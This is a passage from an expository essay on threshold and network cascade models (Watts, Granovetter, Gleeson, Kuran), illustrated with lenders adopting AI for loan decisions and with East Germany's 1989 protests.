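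|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 5 | 19% | 0.34 | 1.6 lenders |
| 0.15 | 6 | 31% | 0.80 | 5.6 lenders |
| 0.14 | 7 | 45% | 1.53 | no limit |

At a threshold of 0.15, nearly a third of the lenders would delegate as soon as one contact did, but they are too scattered among stable lenders for any single lender to set off a global cascade. At 0.14, a global cascade becomes possible.

The change happens when the threshold falls to one seventh, about 14.3%, and lenders with exactly seven contacts become vulnerable. They make up 14% of the industry and each exposes six others, so they add 0.73 to the gain ratio. A fall in the threshold from 16.6% to 14.4% would have no effect, because it makes no additional lender vulnerable. Someone tracking lenders' attitudes over those years would see them warm to delegation with no visible result, and might well expect the next small change to do as little.

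Eight contacts has to be an average here. If every lender had exactly eight, one adopter would be 12.5% of a lender's contacts, below the 14% threshold, so no lender would be vulnerable.

The calculation also assumes that watching is mutual, but a small lender may watch a large bank that doesn't watch it back. Dodds and colleagues give the condition for one-way links, where the factor k − 1 becomes the number of others who watch the tipped member. Suppose each lender watches eight others on average and is watched by eight on average, and that the two numbers are unrelated. The gain ratios then rise to 0.80, 1.53 and 2.51, so the window is already open at a threshold of 0.15. With mutual links, the lenders that are easiest to tip have few contacts and so can influence few others. One-way links remove this limit, because a lender that watches only three rivals may be watched by thirty.

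### How often a seed succeeds

A gain ratio above 1 means only that a global cascade can happen. Harris, Payne and Dodds (2011), in *Direct computation of contagion triggering probabilities for generalized and bipartite random networks*, show how to find the probability that it does. Let q be the chance that adoption passed along one link goes on to become global. For that to happen, the member at the end of the link must be vulnerable, and at least one of its other k − 1 links must succeed in turn. Therefore

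q = Σ (k·p_k/z) · F(1/k) · [1 − (1 − q)^(k−1)].

A computer can solve for q by starting from a guess and repeating the calculation until the value stops changing. A seed with k contacts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. In the example with a mean of eight contacts, a random seed has no chance of success at a threshold of 0.15 and about an 81% chance at 0.14.

The next table keeps the threshold at 0.18 and varies the mean number of contacts in a very large network. The window runs from about 1.02 to about 5.76 contacts. The last column gives the size of the largest connected part of the network, which is the most that any cascade can cover.

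| Mean number of contacts z | Chance that a random seed sets off a global cascade | Largest connected part of the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 14% | 18% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 87% | 94% |
| 4 | 87% | 98% |
| 5 | 70% | 99.3% |
| 5.3 | 54% | 99.5% |
| 5.6 | 26% | 99.6% |
| 5.74 | 4.6% | 99.7% |
| 5.8 | 0 | 99.7% |

Within the window, global cascades are thus rare only near the edges. This is easy to miss because Watts describes them in his abstract as occurring very rarely, and *A Simple Model of Fads and Cascading Failures* (Watts 2000), an early version of the paper, also sets out to explain "very rare, but very large cascades". In the middle of the window, almost any lender that delegated for its own reasons would bring most of the industry with it. If lenders were in that position, several of them would probably have tried delegating by now, and the cascade would be over. An industry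 in which a few lenders have delegated without setting off a cascade is more likely to be near an edge or outside the window.

The window also narrows as thresholds rise. For thresholds between 20% and 25%, it ends at 3.9 contacts. Above 25% there is no window, because the gain ratio is at most 0.84 for any number of contacts. It is not unusual for a lender to wait for a third of its rivals to adopt, and in a random network no single adopter could tip an industry made up entirely of such lenders.

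### Too few contacts, or too many

Watts tested the theory by simulating 1,000 random networks of 10,000 members for every setting, each with one randomly chosen seed. Cascades appeared in roughly the range of z that the condition predicts. They were more frequent than the share of members in the largest vulnerable cluster, because a stable member can also start a cascade if one of its contacts belongs to that cluster. When he counted those stable members too, the predicted frequencies closely matched the simulated ones.

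Successful cascades covered nearly the whole connected part of the network, including the stable members. Watts found this surprising and suggested, without proof, that once the vulnerable cluster has adopted, many stable members have two or three adopting contacts, which is enough to tip them, and they help tip others. The lenders who start a cascade of delegation may therefore have little in common with those who complete it. A lender that would never have followed a single rival can still end up delegating once half its contacts have.

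The window closes at the two edges for different reasons. Near one contact per member, nearly everybody is vulnerable, but the network breaks into small pieces and a cascade runs out of people to reach. In simulations of 1,000 members with z at 1.05, Watts found that cascade sizes follow a power law: the chance of a cascade reaching at least a given size falls in inverse proportion to the square root of that size. Cascades of at least 100 members are thus about a tenth as common as cascades of at least one. An observer would see many small cascades, some medium-sized ones and an occasional large one, and could form some idea of what was possible.

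At the upper edge the network is well connected, but most members have too many contacts for one adopter to tip them. Most seeds touch only stable members or a tiny vulnerable cluster. If a seed does reach the large cluster, the many links carry the cascade almost everywhere. Watts ran 1,000 trials with 1,000 members and z at 6.14. One cascade covered the entire network, and the rest were tiny.

Cascades also take much longer to finish near both edges of the window, as Watts showed by plotting the average time until a cascade stopped for a threshold of 0.18. The gain ratio there is only slightly above 1 (1.01 at 5.74 contacts, for example), so each group of adopters barely replaces itself in the next step. Granovetter's crowd slows down in the same way just past the critical spread of thresholds. Lenders near an edge might delegate one after another for years before anyone could tell a successful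 cascade from a failing one.

### Why the upper edge is hard to anticipate

Watts thought that cascades near the upper edge would be exceptionally hard to predict, because a network just inside the window looks like one that is completely stable. Suppose 20 lenders in different parts of a large industry have delegated, and at most a few close rivals have followed each one. If lenders had 5.8 contacts on average, this would always happen. With 5.74, a global cascade is possible, but the same result would still occur about 39% of the time, so the 20 failures are weak evidence that the industry is safe. Later researchers studied whether the sizes of these small cascades could serve as a warning.

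Studying the lender that finally succeeds would not help much either. It may be no larger, bolder or better known than the 20 that failed, and may just happen to have a contact in the right cluster. Financial journalists would almost certainly still attribute its success to something special about it.

Counting contacts is also less useful than the formula suggests. The formula's edges are exact only for infinitely large networks. At a threshold of 0.18, the upper edge is an average of 5.76 contacts, but Watts saw a global cascade at 6.14. Whitney, in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, examined this discrepancy in simulated networks of 2,000 to 36,000 members. Most of his tests used thresholds that make members with up to eight contacts vulnerable. The theoretical edge for these thresholds is an average of about 10.7 contacts, but networks of 10,000 members still tipped at 11.6.

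In these networks, the clusters of vulnerable members are far too small to carry a cascade. One network had 1,986 vulnerable members in 1,167 clusters, the largest with only 21 members. Whitney found that cascades spread by moving from one cluster to another. When two vulnerable adopters share a stable contact that needs two adopters, that contact adopts and passes the behaviour to a vulnerable member of another cluster. After about ten such steps, there are enough stable adopters to tip one another, and the whole network follows. The theory leaves out this route because the route requires short loops, which are negligible only in infinitely large networks.

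At a given mean number of contacts, the hopping becomes less common as networks grow, so it matters most for small industries. It also depends heavily on chance. Whitney started 2,000 cascades in each of several networks with 9,000 members and nearly identical means, between 11.48 and 11.58 contacts. The number that covered the whole network ranged from 0 to 15. In a similar network that happened to have a vulnerable cluster of 71 members, 188 cascades covered the whole network. He concluded that averages are unlikely to reveal which networks are in danger. A regulator would need to know which lenders watch which others and how many adopters each one is waiting for.

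Watts conceded that he had no data on the sizes of real cascades and could not tell which kind of boundary, if either, describes a given system, but the prediction can be tested. The industry resembles a network with few links if attempts to start delegation vary widely in how far they spread, and one with many links if they either go nowhere or reach everyone.

### Thresholds that differ

Lenders don't all have the same threshold, and Watts found that these differences make a network easier to tip. He drew thresholds from bell curves with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.1 and compared the results with those for a single shared threshold. As the spread increased, the cascade window extended to higher average thresholds and to networks with more contacts per member.

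In the earlier example, with eight contacts on average and a common threshold of 0.18, the gain ratio is 0.34. If thresholds have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.05, the ratio rises to 0.97, just short of the window. At a standard deviation of 0.06 it reaches about 1.2 (leaving out the very few lenders whose thresholds would fall below zero). Either lowering everyone's threshold to 0.14 or spreading thresholds out a little opens the window. As in Granovetter's model, a survey that reported only the average would not show the difference.

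Variety in thresholds helps cascades spread through a network because a lender with a very low threshold can be vulnerable despite having many contacts. A lender with a threshold of 5% is vulnerable with up to 20 contacts. Such lenders are both easy to tip and well placed to tip others, which cannot happen if everyone's threshold is 18%.

If enough members have thresholds close to zero, the upper edge disappears. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal, 2026) examines what happens as the average number of contacts grows without limit. More contacts make each member harder to tip but also give it more others to expose. Which effect is stronger depends on the density of thresholds near zero. If the density grows without limit as thresholds approach zero, the gain ratio grows with every added contact. If the density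 falls to zero there, the gain ratio eventually drops below 1 and the window closes, as it does with a common threshold. If the density levels off at some value between these extremes, the gain ratio settles at that value.

The limiting value is the slope of F at zero, which is the reaction slope in Granovetter's crowd when nobody has adopted. The two match because, as everyone watches more others, the network comes to resemble a crowd in which everyone watches everyone. For example, if lenders' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 36%, the average is again 18%, but the slope at zero is 2.8, so a single lender can set off a global cascade no matter how many rivals each lender watches.

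Dodds makes the same connection and warns that a cascade inside the window need not end with everyone delegating. He simulated a population with two groups of thresholds, one of them near zero. Single seeds set off global cascades however many contacts people had, but in highly connected networks the cascades stopped at half the population, because Granovetter's curve for those thresholds has a stable equilibrium there. Dodds also points out that with some distributions of thresholds, a single seed can never set off a global cascade, even in the sparsest network.

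### Contacts that differ

Variety in the number of contacts has the opposite effect in Watts's calculations. He compared random networks with ones in which most members have very few contacts and a handful have a great many, keeping the average number of contacts the same and giving every member the same threshold. The uneven networks were much harder to tip because their vulnerable members have few contacts, and so hardly anyone to pass adoption on to.

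This finding depends on whether the typical member is already vulnerable. If every lender has exactly eight contacts, no one is vulnerable at a threshold of 14% and the network cannot tip, while the random network of lenders has a gain ratio of 1.53. At 12.5%, everyone in the uniform network is vulnerable and its gain ratio is 7, compared with 2.5 in the random network. Variety in the number of contacts therefore helps a cascade when the typical member has too many contacts to be vulnerable, and hinders it when the typical member is already vulnerable. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal found that the most uneven of their networks had the narrowest windows, and they also caution against treating this as a general rule.

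### Well-connected seeds

If a company selling an AI system could choose which lender delegates first, it might choose the one that most others watch. A well-connected lender is unlikely to be vulnerable, but a seed doesn't need to be, because it adopts for its own reasons. Each of its contacts gives it another chance to reach the large vulnerable cluster. Watts approximated the probability that a seed with k contacts sets off a large cascade as 1 − (1 − S)^k, where S is the share of the network in that cluster. When S is small, this is close to k times S, so a seed with ten times as many contacts is about ten times as likely to succeed.

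The size of that advantage depends on how far the best-connected members stand out from the rest, and near the lower edge they stand out a lot. At a threshold of 0.18 and a mean of 1.1 contacts, about one member in a thousand has six or more contacts. The formula of Harris and colleagues gives a seed with six contacts a 59% chance of success, four times that of a random seed. Near the upper edge, at a mean of 5.6 contacts, an equally rare seed has about 15 contacts and a 56% chance of success, only about twice that of a random seed.

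Most cascades near the upper edge therefore begin with ordinary members, because there are so many of them. With an average of 5.6 contacts, lenders with 12 or more make up 1.2% of the industry. If the first lender to delegate is chosen at random, they would start about one in forty of the global cascades. In a very uneven network, where hundreds of smaller banks watch a few large ones, the same formula implies that the large banks would start a much larger share. Persuading one of them to delegate first would be far more likely to tip the industry than persuading a lender picked at random.

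## 2004 to 2020: what later models corrected

Watts's calculations start with one lender. In practice, several lenders might delegate in the same year, because a vendor has cut its price or a regulator has told them to. Even an industry well outside the cascade window can tip if enough lenders delegate at once.

### Large seeds

*Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (Gleeson and Cahalane, 2007) showed that the conditions for a global cascade depend sensitively on the size of the seed. A larger seed can tip some members that need two adopting contacts, which a single seed cannot do early on. After 1% of lenders delegate, a lender with eight contacts has about one chance in 370 of having at least two that delegate. In a large industry some lenders will be in this position, and each one that delegates makes it more likely that others will have two delegating contacts.

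The calculation resembles Granovetter's. Let s be the share of members in the seed, picked at random. Let q be the chance that the member at the end of a link adopts without any push from the member at the other end. It is either in the seed or sees enough adopters among its other k − 1 contacts. In a network without short loops, this means

q = s + (1 − s)·G(q),

where G(q) is the chance, averaged over all links, that enough of those k − 1 contacts have adopted, if each has done so with probability q. The slope of G at zero is the gain ratio R, which counts only vulnerable members. As q grows, members that need two adopters begin to contribute and G bends upwards, which can create a tipping point that no single seed would reach.

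Suppose lenders watch eight others on average and have a threshold of 20%. The gain ratio is 0.34, so one lender cannot set off a global cascade. Solving the equation shows that a seed of just under 0.83% of the industry leaves adoption below 4%, while a slightly larger seed leads nearly all lenders to adopt.

Whitney (2009), in *A Dynamic Model Of Cascades On Random Networks With A Threshold Rule*, found similar numbers in simulated networks of 4,500 members. The table gives the seed size at which roughly one attempt in five produced a cascade through the whole network.

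| Threshold | Mean number of contacts | Seed size, out of 4,500 | Share of the network | Seed needed if everyone watched everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 32 | 0.7% | 900 |
| 20% | 11.5 | 90 | 2.0% | 900 |
| 25% | 8 | 121 | 2.7% | 1,125 |
| 25% | 11.5 | 215 | 4.8% | 1,125 |

The equation gives a critical seed of 37 members for the first row, close to the 32 Whitney observed. He also found that the required seed grows in proportion to the network, and that the change from certain failure to certain success happens within about 10% of the sizes shown. In the last row, if a government required 180 lenders to delegate, few others would follow, but if it required 270, almost the whole industry would.

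Watts had found that, as members gain contacts, cascades grow gradually in size at the lower edge of the window but jump in size at the upper edge. Gleeson and Cahalane showed that under some conditions the size jumps at the lower edge too. An industry whose lenders watch few others may therefore tip with less warning than Watts's results suggest.

### Cascades that nearly die

A cascade that starts from a seed close to the critical size can almost stop and then spread across the network. In Whitney's simulations with an average of 11.5 contacts and a threshold of 25%, a seed of 220 brought in fewer new adopters at each step until hardly any were joining. The cascade usually stopped there, but occasionally it continued with very few new adopters per step, then grew again and swept the network. Watts's condition does not cover this case, because it describes cascades that expand from the start.

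Whitney explained the recovery by counting the members that are one adopter short of their threshold. When only one or two members join at each step, practically nobody gains two adopting contacts at once, so only members that are one short can join next. If there are N of them in a network of n, and each new adopter has on average z_F links to members that have not adopted, then a new adopter tips N·z_F/n others. The cascade can sustain itself once N·z_F/n reaches 1, so N must be at least n/z_F. In one of Whitney's examples z_F was about 7.25, so about 620 of the 4,500 members had to be one short. Almost every cascade in which N passed the required number swept the network, and almost all the others died out.

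The early part of the cascade matters even when it fades, because it moves many members to within one adopter of their thresholds. The outcome then depends a good deal on chance. Two runs with different seeds of the same size could differ by 30% to 50% in the number who adopted at a given step, and a step with unusually many adopters was sometimes enough to keep the cascade going.

So a year in which hardly any lender delegates is weak evidence that delegation has stopped spreading. If a regulator asked lenders how many more rivals would have to delegate before they did too, and one in seven answered "one", delegation could soon spread through the industry despite the quiet year.

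### When several contacts must go first

Some lenders might never follow a single rival, however few they watch. A lender that fears standing out may want to see two or three others approve loans automatically first. Sociologists call this complex contagion, a term that Damon Centola and Michael Macy developed in a 2007 article on the weakness of long ties. A simple contagion, such as a disease, can spread through one contact, but a complex one requires reinforcement from several sources. The main consequence, as Harris and Topaz summarize it, is that long-range ties speed up a simple contagion but may not help a complex one, and may even hinder it, because each tie delivers only a single exposure.

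In a hypothetical circle of 1,000 lenders, each watches the two nearest on either side and delegates once two of those four have. If two neighbours delegate, the lender on each side of the pair sees both and follows. Adoption then spreads by one lender per round in each direction, reaching everyone in 499 rounds.

Replacing two of the 2,000 links stops the cascade. The lenders immediately to the left and right of the starting pair each stop watching the farther member of the pair and instead watch someone on the opposite side of the circle. Each now sees only one adopter, as do the lenders beyond them, so no one outside the original pair adopts. If one adopting contact had been enough, the same replacements would have sped up adoption by carrying it directly to the far side.

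Watts's random networks consist almost entirely of such long ties, so they understate how well a close-knit group can spread a behaviour. Watts and Dodds (2009), in *Threshold Models of Social Influence*, simulated two more realistic kinds of network. They built one by replacing each member of a random network with a small group and linking people within groups and between neighbouring groups. In the other, people were more likely to know one another if they were close in some respect, such as profession or location, or had acquaintances in common.

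In both networks, a single seed could set off a large cascade at higher average numbers of contacts than in a random network. In the network of linked groups, the minimum average number of contacts needed for large cascades was also considerably higher, for reasons Watts and Dodds did not fully understand.

They then compared ten seeds scattered at random with ten from the same group. In an ordinary random network, the choice did not change the cascade window. Ten seeds are a negligible share of a very large network, and only raise the chance of a cascade where one seed could already start one. In the networks with groups, seeds from the same group worked over a much wider range. They could start a cascade when people had on average ten times as many contacts as the best-connected vulnerable member, and even when hardly anyone was vulnerable.

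If lenders resemble these networks, delegation would spread more readily from ten lenders in one city who all watch one another than from ten scattered across a country, even though a national count of adopters would be the same in both cases.

*Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020) examined networks made of several modules, or groups with many links inside them and fewer between them. Even a cascade that filled one module could spread to another only if the connection between them exceeded a critical level. That level did not depend on which members adopted first.

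*Cascades on Networks with Functional Structure* (2025) adds that a single seed can produce cascades of two different sizes in the same network. In one simulation with a million members, about 10% of seeds led to the larger size and about 10% to an intermediate one. The standard analysis revealed only the larger size, and it can even miss every size that occurs. Suppose lenders in a small country watch lenders in two large neighbouring countries, while lenders in each large country watch only those at home. A seed in either large country may tip that country and the small one, and a seed in the small country can tip only that country. The standard analysis would predict that all three countries tip, which no single seed can cause.

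### How much influential lenders matter

Marketing research has long held that a minority of unusually influential people shapes what everyone else does. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, tested this idea in computer simulations. Under most of the conditions they tried, a critical mass of easily influenced people drove the large cascades. Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced* reported that the advantage of influential people was sometimes too small to measure. In a few networks, influential people's ideas spread much further, but the researchers thought real networks were unlikely to resemble those.

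The result fits Watts's model, in which a well-connected seed has a large advantage only near an edge of the cascade window or in a very uneven network. Lending could be such a network, but that depends on who watches whom, and nobody can determine that from simulations of other networks.

Influential lenders also make a large seed more efficient, because a seed's effect in the equation above depends on the share of links that lead to its members. If a regulator chose lenders with 16 contacts each, twice the average, about 19 would have the same effect as 37 chosen at random. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* likewise found that fewer seeds could start a cascade if they were well connected. But even the best-chosen 19 need many easily persuaded followers. In the example, the gain comes almost entirely from lenders that would delegate after seeing one or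 two others do so.

### New adopters every year, and lenders that refuse

In the models so far, every seed acts at the beginning and everyone else only reacts. But some lenders will delegate for their own reasons in later years. Ruan, Iñiguez, Karsai and Kertész added this to a threshold model in 2015. In their model, spontaneous adopters arrive at a steady rate, and some members never adopt, whatever their contacts do.

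In 2016, Karsai and colleagues applied a model of this type to data on how a paid service spread among users of Skype, the internet calling app. Adoptions triggered by a single adopting contact had only local effects. The service spread through the network mainly because people kept adopting it spontaneously, which is not what one would expect from Watts's account of a large vulnerable cluster.

Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, point out that in a model with a constant flow of spontaneous adopters, adoption always continues until everyone who would adopt under some conditions has done so. Refusers, who never adopt, set the final level and slow the approach to it.

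Suppose that in the industry of 4,500 lenders, with eight contacts on average and a threshold of 20%, each year 0.1% of lenders, or four or five, delegate for their own reasons. None of them alone can set off a global cascade, but together they reach the critical number, 37, after a little more than eight years. By then about 160 lenders have delegated, counting followers, and almost all the others follow. If a randomly scattered 20% of lenders would never delegate, the critical number rises to about 58 and the wait to about 13 years, because some of the other lenders' contacts will never delegate.

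In such an industry, being outside Watts's window no longer means being safe from a cascade. One lender can start a cascade now only if the industry is inside the window, but a cascade will still come later outside it, provided that spontaneous adopters keep arriving and thresholds stay where they are, which is unlikely over thirteen years.

It also becomes harder to tell whether lenders are copying one another, reacting separately to the same cheaper model or, as Porter and Gleeson add, acting alike because connected lenders were similar to begin with. If they are copying one another, a regulator that keeps a few prominent lenders from delegating may hold back many more, but otherwise this would do almost nothing.

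### Chance in individual decisions

Granovetter's firms know exactly when their thresholds have been met and never act early or late. Macy and Evtushenko relaxed this. In their version, a firm with threshold T takes part with probability

1/(1 + e^(m(T − L)))

when L% of firms are already taking part. The number m sets how strictly firms keep to their thresholds, and most of the simulations used 0.2. A firm ten points short of its threshold then joins about 12% of the time, and one 25 points short less than 1% of the time. Firms that have joined can also drop out.

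Macy and Evtushenko found that chance in each decision made the total more predictable, not less, as one would expect. At Granovetter's critical values, only a quarter of their random groups had tipped with strict thresholds. Once m was 0.2, nearly everyone joined in every group within about 25 rounds. They got the same result when they kept the strict threshold but had each firm do the opposite of what it prescribes 3% of the time.

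They explain that erratic individuals bridge the gaps at which a strict cascade would stop. This also appears on Granovetter's curve. In a large group, making everyone's threshold fuzzy affects the average outcome in the same way as spreading strict thresholds more widely. With m at 0.2, the fuzziness has a standard deviation of about 9. Combined with the critical spread of 12.2, it gives an effective spread of about 15, well past the point where the low equilibrium disappears. So chance removes the unpredictability at 12.2 partly by moving the critical spread to roughly 8.

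The simulations support this reading. Macy and Evtushenko found another region of high unpredictability, in groups with fewer willing members. These groups reliably fail to start when thresholds are strict, but when thresholds are fuzzy, a member sometimes acts out of character and sets off a cascade, which they call spontaneous instigation. In their simulations, chance errors rescued cascades that would otherwise have failed, but never stopped any that would have succeeded. They suggest that unexpected successes are usually due to someone's uncharacteristic behaviour, and unexpected failures to who happened to be in the group.

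Group size also matters. In groups of 1,000, everyone joined within about ten rounds. In groups of ten, outcomes still varied by 21 percentage points (one standard deviation) after 100 rounds, not much less than the 27 points with strict thresholds. A national industry of thousands of small lenders may therefore be easier to forecast than one of ten large banks.

Macy and Evtushenko let members drop out because otherwise everybody would eventually join by accident. It is not obvious whether a model of lenders should do the same. A lender that has run a three-month trial can go back to its loan officers, so the fuzzy threshold describes it fairly well. But one that has dismissed them cannot easily go back, and each accidental adoption then adds to a growing seed, as in the Skype model.

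### From a network back to Granovetter's curve

Granovetter had to assume a threshold distribution. Wiedermann and colleagues derived one from a network in which everyone has the same threshold. They call the members who adopt whatever others do certainly active, and write a for their share of the population. Another share, c, would adopt if enough of their contacts did, and the rest never will. Granovetter's formula becomes

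r(t+1) = a + c·F(r(t)).

To find F, suppose that lenders have ten contacts on average and adopt when more than half of their contacts have. When a fraction r of the industry has adopted, the number of adopters among a lender's contacts follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10r, and the number of non-adopters follows one with mean 10(1 − r). F(r) is the chance that the adopters outnumber the non-adopters. If 30% of the industry has delegated, about 7% of lenders have a majority of adopters among their contacts. The figure is 44% when half the industry has delegated and 87% when 70% has.

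The lenders all have the same threshold and differ only in which other lenders they watch. Someone who saw only the national totals would conclude that their thresholds vary widely, with some lenders delegating at 30% and others waiting until more than 70%. Wiedermann and colleagues note that a member who joins late may just be in a remote part of the network, rather than especially reluctant. A regulator that interviewed the last lenders to delegate, to learn what had worried them, might find nothing unusual.

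The formula fits simulated networks of 100,000 members well near an equilibrium, but less well in the middle of a cascade at intermediate thresholds, because adopters cluster together. The derivation covers only random networks.

The revised model can settle at a low or a high level of participation, with a tipping point between them. In one set of simulations, 56% of the population was willing to adopt in principle. At a threshold of 20%, large cascades began once the share of certainly active people reached about 5%. At thresholds of 50% and 80%, large cascades never occurred. When everyone was willing, they also occurred at 50%, but not at 80%. Refusers can therefore shrink a cascade or prevent it entirely, at least if no new spontaneous adopters arrive.

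The two levels also make a cascade hard to undo, as Granovetter and Soong described with temporary price cuts. To reduce participation, a government would have to push the number of committed or willing lenders well below the level at which the industry tipped.

Wiedermann and colleagues assume that thresholds change over years or decades, that people move between the willing and unwilling groups over months or years, and that they react to one another within days or months. Delegation to AI may not follow that order, because a better model may turn many refusers into willing adopters before lenders have finished reacting to one another.

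### Withstanding any shock of a given size

All of these results concern typical networks or average outcomes. Harris and Topaz instead asked what would guarantee that a particular institution withstands a shock, whichever members it hits. They studied harmful conduct inside institutions, but the mathematics applies to any yes-or-no choice that people do not reverse. A bank could use it to study departments that might delegate their decisions.

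Each department has a threshold, the total pressure needed to make it delegate. Head office supplies some of that pressure through cost targets and rules, whatever the other departments do. Subtracting this from the threshold gives the department's net threshold. Each other department adds pressure if it delegates, and the amounts can differ. The bank can withstand any shock that hits up to k departments if and only if, for every department, the k largest of these amounts add up to less than its net threshold.

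Suppose the other departments would put pressures of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on the mortgage department, whose net threshold is 1.5. The two largest add up to 1.4, so no two departments can tip it, but the three largest add up to 1.6, so those three can. Only the first step matters, because if no department follows the initial ones, the pressure on the others never rises.

In a flat organization, where every department exerts about the same pressure w, the bank withstands shocks that hit fewer than θ/w departments, where θ is the lowest net threshold. In a hierarchy, the limit depends on the department under the most concentrated pressure from a few powerful ones. The average department is a poor guide to either limit. Head office can also weaken the bank by setting a tougher cost target, which lowers every net threshold without changing any department's opinion of AI.

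The guarantee is strict, since even one follower counts as a cascade. The industry of 4,500 lenders fails the test for a single adopter, because any lender with five or fewer contacts would delegate if one of them did. Yet the whole industry tips only after about 37 randomly chosen lenders delegate. The test is better suited to settings where even one follower would be serious, such as hospital departments that delegate treatment decisions. It also requires estimating every threshold and every pressure. A bank could attempt this for its own departments, but a regulator would struggle to do it for an entire industry.

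Harris and Topaz show that a computer can efficiently find the least costly repair, which combines lower standing pressure with weaker influence between members. A bank might drop a target for automated decisions, or stop circulating a ranking of departments by cost per case. Weaker influence also has a drawback, because departments learn good practice from one another. Harris and Topaz prove that in some cases an institution cannot be responsive enough to coordinate its members and also protect the most exposed of them.

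They also consider a large institution with two groups, one easier to tip than the other. Contact with the steadier group can hold back a group that would tip on its own, but only if the members of the easily tipped group do not pay too much attention to one another. Once that attention passes a sharp limit, a small shock is enough to tip them. If online lenders and traditional banks follow the same pattern, delegation could take off among the online lenders just because they had stopped comparing themselves with the banks, even if no one's threshold had changed.

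## 1989 to 2021: attempts to foresee real cascades

A yearly survey of those online lenders would give no warning, because their opinions of AI never changed. But theorists can construct such cases at will, so they do not prove that real cascades come as a surprise. When real cascades do, it may be because people hide the thresholds that would make them act, because chance decides who acts first, or because observers know a good deal about individuals but follow only the average, which in Granovetter's model is a poor guide to the outcome. Anonymous questions could uncover hidden thresholds, and observers who have the individual answers can use those instead of the average. They cannot remove chance, but they can estimate how much it matters.

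### East Germany in 1989

In June 1953, half a million East Germans joined a revolt, and the state suppressed it by force. For the next 36 years, mass demonstrations were unheard of. On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered at Leipzig's St Nicholas Church, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1997) gives a peak of more than 300,000 on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell three days later, and within a year East Germany no longer existed.

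The economist Timur Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, asked why almost nobody had foreseen the East European revolutions of 1989. He had arranged for a survey of East Germans in early 1990 to include a question on whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, 18% had expected it but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

Kuran had published his explanation before the event, in April 1989. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) collected evidence that the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised even people with excellent information and much to lose. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure, and he fled 16 months later. In spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini was publicly predicting the Shah's fall but told close associates that the Shah would survive.

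Kuran argued that people who dislike a government often pretend to support it, which he called preference falsification. In his model, each person publicly sides with either the government or the opposition. Let x, a number between 0 and 1, be how strongly the person privately prefers the opposition, and let S be the share of the population they expect to side with it openly. Then

value of siding with the government = f(1 − S) + N(1 − x),

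value of siding with the opposition = F(S) + N(x).

The functions f and F are the social rewards each side offers, which grow with that side's public support. N is the satisfaction of speaking honestly. The person's threshold is the value of S at which the two sums are equal.

Suppose all three functions are straight lines and both sides reward their supporters equally well. If social rewards and honesty matter equally, someone with an x of 0.8 joins the opposition once 20% of the population has. If social rewards matter twice as much as honesty, the same person joins only at 35%. A government can therefore raise thresholds without changing anyone's private opinion of it.

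### Ten people and one changed mind

Kuran illustrates the consequences with societies of ten people, which work like the ten lenders. The table shows two of his societies, A and B, and adds a third, C. In each, one person's threshold falls from 20% to 10%.

| Society | Thresholds (%) | Average before the change | Open opponents before | Open opponents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 | 9 |
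| B | 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 48 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0, eight people at 20, 60 | 22 | 1 | 10 |

Before the change, all three societies have a single dissident and look equally calm, even though people in C are on average far readier to rebel than people in A. A and B differ in only one person's threshold, yet the same small change produces a revolution in A and one extra dissident in B.

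The table illustrates two of the reasons for surprise. An observer who saw only public behaviour could not tell the three societies apart, because the thresholds are hidden. An observer who surveyed the thresholds accurately but reported only their average would judge C to be at far greater risk than A, although both tip after the same change, and would see almost no difference between A and B.

People in Kuran's model hide their preferences, so everyone can count the open opponents correctly and still learn nothing about who would follow them. In Granovetter's crowd, by contrast, some adoptions are hidden, and people miscount those who have already acted.

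Communist governments made thresholds even harder to observe by keeping opinion research secret. Czechoslovakia's bulletin on public opinion reminded researchers not to share it even with friends and acquaintances. Kuran concluded that revolutions would continue to surprise the world. Almost three decades later, *The Logic of Revolutions* (Kuran and Romero, 2019) still described them as typically unforeseeable, because observers cannot see what makes people join and each person's decision depends on the others'.

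*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, a simulation study, found that with some refinements Kuran's theory reproduces the pattern of rare but sweeping political cascades. The study also treats what each citizen knows about the whole society as an important variable that Kuran had left implicit. A lender that watches only local rivals may likewise miss a change that a national trade association could see.

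### What the crowds in Leipzig told people

Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. In her account, many East Germans had bad experiences with the state but did not know how common those experiences were. They learned something from each demonstration about how many others were unhappy, and once they knew, the government could not survive. Later demonstrations revealed less, and the protests slowly died out.

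Lohmann argues that the political effect of a crowd depends on how its size compares with what people expected, and that moderates count for more than committed activists. A crowd of 10,000 can encourage others if they expected 2,000 and discourage them if they expected 50,000. Watts and Dodds point out that informational cascade models and threshold models make incompatible assumptions, although authors often illustrate both with the same examples. In informational cascade models, the order in which someone observes other people's choices matters, while in threshold models only the number or share does. A forecaster who used Granovetter's formula for Leipzig would have left out the crowd size people expected.

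Nearly every account says that 70,000 people took part in the decisive demonstration of 9 October 1989, but the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp argues in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹* (2012) that this figure is wrong and became common knowledge anyway.

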